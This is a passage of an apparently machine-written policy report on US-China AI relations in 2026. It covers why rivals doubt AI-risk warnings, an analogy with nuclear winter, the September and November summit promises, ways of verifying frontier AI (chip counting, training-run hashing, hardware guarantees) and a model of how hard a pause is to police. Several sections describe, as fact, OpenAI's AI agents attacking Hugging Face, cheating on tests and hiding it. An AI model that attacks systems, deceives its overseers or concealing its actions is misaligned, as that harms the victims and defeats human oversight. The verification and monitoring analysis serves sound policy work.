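Chinese concern also began before the attack, though the attack gave Chinese writers a vivid example and an American culprit. In a February interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should be the top priority. The two governments agreed in May to start talks on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Shanghai conference where Xi called for AI to remain safe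 and controllable opened on 17 July, three days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the attackers.

The Qiushi essay doesn't propose a slowdown either. It blames unnamed countries for destroying trust through repeated export controls, and suggests cooperating first on less sensitive subjects such as public health and disaster relief. It might still influence Americans who think like Bessent, because a Chinese government that fears losing control of AI is more likely to hold back. But China gave up nothing by publishing it, and a leadership that only wanted an end to export controls could have approved the same words.

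### Why a rival might not believe the warning

A leader that warns of danger gains if its rivals slow down, whether or not the danger is real. In the first table, a leader that privately thinks the cost is 10 gets 50 if both countries race, but 74 if it frightens its rival into holding back and then races alone. A leader that sincerely thinks the cost is 40 also wants its rival to hold back. Since both kinds of leader have a reason to give the same warning, the rival learns little from hearing it.

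Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. It expects the leader to give a warning 90% of the time if the danger is serious and 60% of the time if it isn't. After a warning, the rival should raise its estimate to only 27%. If warning required the leader to give up so much that it would do so only 10% of the time when the danger wasn't serious, but still 90% of the time when it was, the rival's estimate should rise to 69%.

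Companies face the same suspicion at home. In October 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In regulatory capture, an industry bends the rules to its own benefit, for example by supporting safety requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford. Large companies can afford tests and audits more easily than small ones. But the New York lawmaker Alex Bores points out that technology companies often pay lobbyists to oppose what they say in public, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Those efforts suggest that OpenAI isn't trying to use audits against its competitors, but they also make its warnings seem less credible, since it resisted a rule that would have let outsiders check its safety.

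Others think the warnings are sincere but exaggerated. The commentary on the Qiushi website quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this argument, because the agents caused harm and hid their cheating without any humanlike ambition. But overpowering a government is much harder than cheating in a test, and experts disagree about how likely AI is to do it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to catastrophes such as a permanent loss of human control. A rival can therefore reasonably doubt the warnings, though it would be rash to ignore them.

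### What would make a warning more convincing

The best evidence is something the rival can reproduce. A Chinese laboratory doesn't have to believe OpenAI if it can give its own agents very hard problems in a secure environment and watch them cheat. Hugging Face, the victim, also published its own account, with evidence from its systems. However, a laggard's models may behave well only because they aren't yet capable of behaving worse, so a clean result could falsely reassure it. The leader could let foreign scientists test its models, but they would learn about the models' abilities as well as their problems.

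Independent investigators can help when outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. METR and Redwood corrected the public account of the agents' motives, which is a good sign that they were not just repeating what OpenAI told them. A Chinese official might still distrust two American organisations that worked on terms set by OpenAI. A team that included Chinese scientists would be more convincing in Beijing, but OpenAI would be very reluctant to show that team the transcripts.

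Warnings are also easier to believe when they hurt the person who gives them. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, gave up a job at Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. This reflects badly on OpenAI, but equally on its competitors. OpenAI's admission about the break-in at Hugging Face was more damaging, though Hugging Face had already reported it to the police and might have identified the attacker anyway.

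The clearest way for a leader to show that it believes its own warning would be to slow down before its rivals do. OpenAI's pause was a small example. Anthropic has let outsiders watch its work, as Amodei's plan requires, but METR found that the company was still speeding up.

Scientists can also carry a warning across borders, because a government is more likely to trust its own experts than a rival's chief executive. Experts from Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019, according to CISS (2026). Talks like these give a government's scientists a chance to question the evidence before they vouch for it, though they can't force the government to act.

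### What happened with nuclear winter

In the 1980s scientists on both sides of the Cold War tried to persuade their governments of a shared danger. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, reported in *Science* that smoke from cities and forests burning in a nuclear war could block out the sun and lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25°C. A country that launched a successful first strike might therefore starve even if its enemy did not retaliate.

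The warning had several advantages that AI warnings need. Two Soviet scientists, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, soon found severe cooling with their own climate model, adapted from an American one. American and Soviet scientists discussed the results publicly over a satellite link between Washington and Moscow. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who chaired a committee of Soviet scientists that publicised the research, later became an adviser to Gorbachev.

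Reagan certainly heard the warning. In a New York Times interview in February 1985 he mentioned nuclear winter and said that a nuclear war could "wipe out the earth as we know it". But he had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983, and the television film *The Day After* and a war scare that autumn had also disturbed him. His government did not change its plans. A Pentagon report in March 1985 accepted that nuclear winter was possible, and used it as a further argument for deterrence and missile defence. *Both sides could accept the danger and still disagree about what to do.*

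The best evidence that nuclear winter research influenced Soviet policy comes from Gorbachev. In an interview in 2000, he said that the American and Russian models had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. But he said this many years later, and it flatters him. In 1984, American intelligence agencies had expected the Soviet government to use nuclear winter as propaganda without changing its forces, and the Soviet stockpile did keep growing until about 1986. Gorbachev also had economic reasons to cut spending, and the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 gave him a real example of radioactive fallout. The research probably strengthened his wish for disarmament and gave him arguments for it, but there is little sign that it changed Soviet policy by itself.

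In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a more detailed model of nuclear winter, which showed much milder cooling. Officials who had never liked the theory could then dismiss it, although later models again found severe effects. If AI researchers present the worst case as settled, officials could likewise dismiss their warnings when a later study finds less danger.

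The warning about nuclear winter was in one way easier for governments to accept than a warning about AI misalignment. They already wanted to avoid firing their weapons, and they could prevent nuclear winter that way without giving the weapons up. To heed a warning about misalignment, they would have to delay something they badly want to build. But researchers can study AI agents that misbehave today and show a rival's scientists how to look for the same behaviour in their own agents, whereas nobody could test nuclear winter by fighting a small nuclear war.

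## What the United States and China promised each other in 2026, and what could be checked

Between September and November 2026, the United States and China promised to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. According to the American side, they also promised to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. Neither country agreed to slow its AI development that year.

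### The September summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results afterward. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. The two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries would also agree "as soon as possible" on how to communicate in a crisis.

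The American version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), schedules the next meeting to take place "by November" and calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list calls it AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to use the name "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

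The channel could be useful after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick warning from Washington could stop them from retaliating. But Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would call for a warning or what the warning would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments also haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

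A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first applied the promise to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". A drone's choice of a single target would fall under the first version but perhaps not the second.

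In Xinhua's Russian-language report on the meeting, Xi makes a more general appeal for the two countries to coordinate, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the military promise would work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

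It is unclear whether the new dialogue has met. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Chinese and American teams discussed AI shortly before the September summit, which may be why both governments' lists refer to the "next" exchange. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The talks were still due on 17 November, and neither government seems to have announced a separate session by early December, though officials may have held one in Shenzhen. The two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)), which could add some detail.

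### What the promises cost

Neither side conceded much on AI. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

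China made a small concession by agreeing to talk while American chip controls stayed in place, whereas in July 2024 it had suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. In return for talking, China gained recognition as a country the United States has to consult about AI. The United States gained a way to hear about Chinese accidents. The more tangible exchanges in September concerned trade. Each country agreed to treat $30 billion of the other's goods more favourably, and China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

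| Promise | How the other side would notice a breach | What a breach would cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold a dialogue | The meetings stop | Embarrassment, and perhaps harm to the trade deals |
| Warn of serious AI incidents | Only if it learns of an incident in another way | Less chance that the other side believes a later claim of an accident |
| Keep humans in major military decisions | Possibly not until a war | Little, once a war has begun |

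The promise to warn about incidents is the easiest to believe, because each government has its own reasons to keep it. A government that reports small accidents honestly will find it easier to convince its rival that a large accident was not an attack. But a warning also reveals that a project exists and that its safeguards failed, so a government may stay silent if it thinks nobody will trace the incident to it.

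The military promise is the weakest. Removing a human from a decision may take only a software change, which satellites cannot detect, and a commander who is losing to faster machines has a strong reason to make it. Someone who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by AI also technically counts as "involved". The promise may still help officers in both countries who want to argue against full automation.

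### Offering talks while restricting chips

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reports that the new measures cover chips that Chinese organisations can rent in foreign data centres. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. Trump and Xi were warm towards each other in public but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

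Chip export controls could give the United States bargaining power, because it could offer better chips in return for limits on dangerous AI. They may also preserve a lead large enough for American companies to take more care, as Amodei argues.

The offer of chips works only if Chinese leaders think their behaviour affects the controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would gain 20 from better chips and lose 10 by accepting a limit on its AI. If accepting raises the chance of getting the chips from 10% to 80%, the expected gain is 14, which is more than the loss, so China should agree. If it raises the chance only to 30%, the expected gain is 4, and China should refuse.

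Bessent's remarks suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. He praised Trump's "very firm line" on chips and called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In his account of Shenzhen, he mentioned nothing China could do to get the controls lifted. He also said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips. He thought these companies were many years behind, but American leverage will shrink if they catch up.

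Critics of the chip export controls argue that the controls discredit American reassurances. The United States gives up chip sales to maintain the controls, so Chinese leaders have reason to take them more seriously than a speech about stability. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev made this argument about earlier export bans, and the Qiushi essay of November 2026 makes a similar one.

The chip controls are an ambiguous signal, though, because a government might impose them only to protect itself from Chinese cyberattacks or because it hoped to dominate China. The United States could show that it isn't seeking dominance by announcing which export licences it would grant in return for which verified limits on Chinese AI. Until it does something like this, the controls may slow China down, but they are unlikely to persuade it to show restraint.

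### How one country could check another's AI

None of the 2026 promises comes with inspections. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and other authors on how the two countries might add inspections. It examines how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check. For example, they could replace an uncheckable promise to "develop AI responsibly" with one that inspectors could check, such as a promise not to train a model above a certain size in a particular building.

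Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight, which relies roughly on people with access; proof, which relies on evidence that a computer can test; and infrastructure, which relies on the chips and data centres themselves. They find that the methods vary in maturity, and they look at how the two countries could develop them in ways that both would trust. This matters because China is unlikely to accept an inspection device designed only by Americans, and vice versa. The paper doesn't commit either government to anything.

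In the simplest method, each country declares its large data centres, with their chips and power supplies, and lets inspectors visit them. Inspectors count the chips, compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' records, and check that each site's electricity use fits the number of chips. The IAEA accounts for nuclear fuel in a similar way.

Counting chips does not show what they are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a hash of the model they are training, while the developer keeps the full snapshots. Inspectors then pick stretches of the training at random and repeat them. If a repeated stretch does not lead to the next snapshot, the developer has probably lied about the work. Suppose that 1% of the recorded stretches are false. *Inspectors who repeat 300 of them have a 95% chance of finding at least one, even if there are millions.*

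Inspectors also have to look for data centres that nobody declared. The largest use as much electricity as a city, and their cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. Smaller sites are harder to find. If each chip and its cooling need 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 10,000 chips draws 15 megawatts and could be mistaken for a factory. Sales records can help. If manufacturers have sold a million chips and inspectors can find only 950,000, someone has to account for the other 50,000. But some chips will have broken, and the count would have to include those made in China's own factories.

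Once inspectors know about a model, they can test its abilities, as Britain's AI Security Institute already does. Embedded evaluators can also watch how a company trains its models. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask, or the developer may have trained the model to fail the test. Inspectors also need to confirm, for instance with a hash, that they tested the same model the developer uses.

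A more ambitious method would build the rules into the hardware. James Petrie and colleagues call their 2025 proposal flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would block any work that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on how many chips can train one model together. A protective case would disable the chip if anyone tried to tamper with it. The guarantees are "flexible" because governments could change the rules without replacing the chips. The design could require both governments to approve each change.

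This would be a foreclosure guarantee, since the chip would block a forbidden training run instead of just reporting it. But most existing chips lack the necessary hardware, and a government could spend billions trying to defeat the protective case. Each side would also suspect the other of hiding extra controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any.

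| Method | Readiness | What it could expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspecting declared data centres | Counting could start soon; repeating training runs is unproven between rivals | Possible targets for sabotage; training data and methods |
| Finding hidden data centres | Good for very large sites, poor for small ones | How the accuser's spies found the site |
| Testing known models | In use, mostly by testers the developer accepts | The model's dangerous abilities; the tester's secret questions |
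| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Early development, and years from covering most chips | Little about the work, but both sides must examine the chip's design |

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would be an easy place to start, because neither country would have to show the other its models.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

Checking may become harder over time even if nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research and keep building data centres, whose computing power doubles every six months.

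If the follower secretly resumes its work, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. At the beginning of the pause, catching up would take the follower 12 months, twice the original lag. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's work, and it has less to learn as it gets closer.

Gan assumes that four times as much computing power only doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause therefore has four times its original capacity and catches up in 5.7 months. The catch-up time falls by less than three-quarters because extra chips do not help the follower learn from the leader any faster. But the leader still loses half its time to respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

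In the paper's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival detects the cheating too late, but 1 if the rival detects it in time, because the rival then restarts. If the chance of timely detection is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which is less than 2.5 when p is above 32%. Inspectors therefore need to catch only about a third of violations in time to deter cheating.

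With less time, inspectors have to work faster to catch the same share, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. The table uses Gan's results.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
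| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain disappears at month 18.9, when a country that cheated would need 6.9 months to catch up. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation is fast enough on the first day but would be too slow after a year.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can never start. The limit falls to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its work, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. It rises to month 25.5 if the two countries also promise, and verify, that the follower does as much safety research as the leader. The five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project would need much cheaper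 monitoring or other safeguards.

Chip controls have two opposite effects in this model. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to start, so keeping chips from the follower gives inspectors more time. But if controls make the follower expect to do worse in a race, they can weaken its interest in a deal that preserves the leader's advantage. When Gan raises the leader's expected share of control from 50% to 55%, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

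Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. In the model, being overtaken also counts as a strategic defeat in itself. If the follower in the same scenario cheats from the first day while the leader waits out a full three-year pause, the follower overtakes the leader's paused models, but the leader still reaches the final stage of development first. Cheating is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead. The finding that response time shrinks is more robust, because it depends on little more than growth in computing power. Countries could prevent this shrinkage by also freezing the number of chips, but they would then lose some of the ordinary uses of AI that the pause allows.

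### When checking helps and when it doesn't

Checking makes an agreement more stable if it reveals cheating in time and the other side would then respond. The danger of a race gives both countries a reason to pause, but when that danger is extreme, the second condition can fail. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so the rival has no reason to fear inspectors. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then works for about four months.

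Inspectors have an easier job in a trust dilemma, where each country wants to hold back as long as its rival does. In the earlier example, a country needed to be 60% confident that its rival would hold back. If it starts at 50% and inspectors who would catch 40% of cheats find nothing, its confidence should rise to about 63%, which is just enough.

Inspections can also prevent an agreement by exposing too much. Gan counts only the resources that inspections use, but cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it requires can threaten a country's security. In the main example, each country is only 0.64 better off at the start after subtracting the resources used for monitoring, so even an honest country would refuse to admit inspectors who would learn secrets worth 0.7 to it. A list of data centres could also be used to choose targets, and China would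 surely notice this because some American writers recommend threatening to sabotage such sites.

False alarms are another danger, and Gan's main model leaves them out. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of cheating each year, and inspectors raise an alarm 60% of the time if it cheats and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Only 24% of alarms would then be real, and a rival that restarted its work after every alarm would usually end the agreement by mistake. If a second, independent and equally accurate check also raised an alarm, the chance of cheating would rise to about 65%.

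The two governments therefore need a way to ask each other questions before they act on an alarm. The channel they agreed to in September could serve this purpose, but only if they decide that a warehouse full of undeclared chips counts as an "incident".
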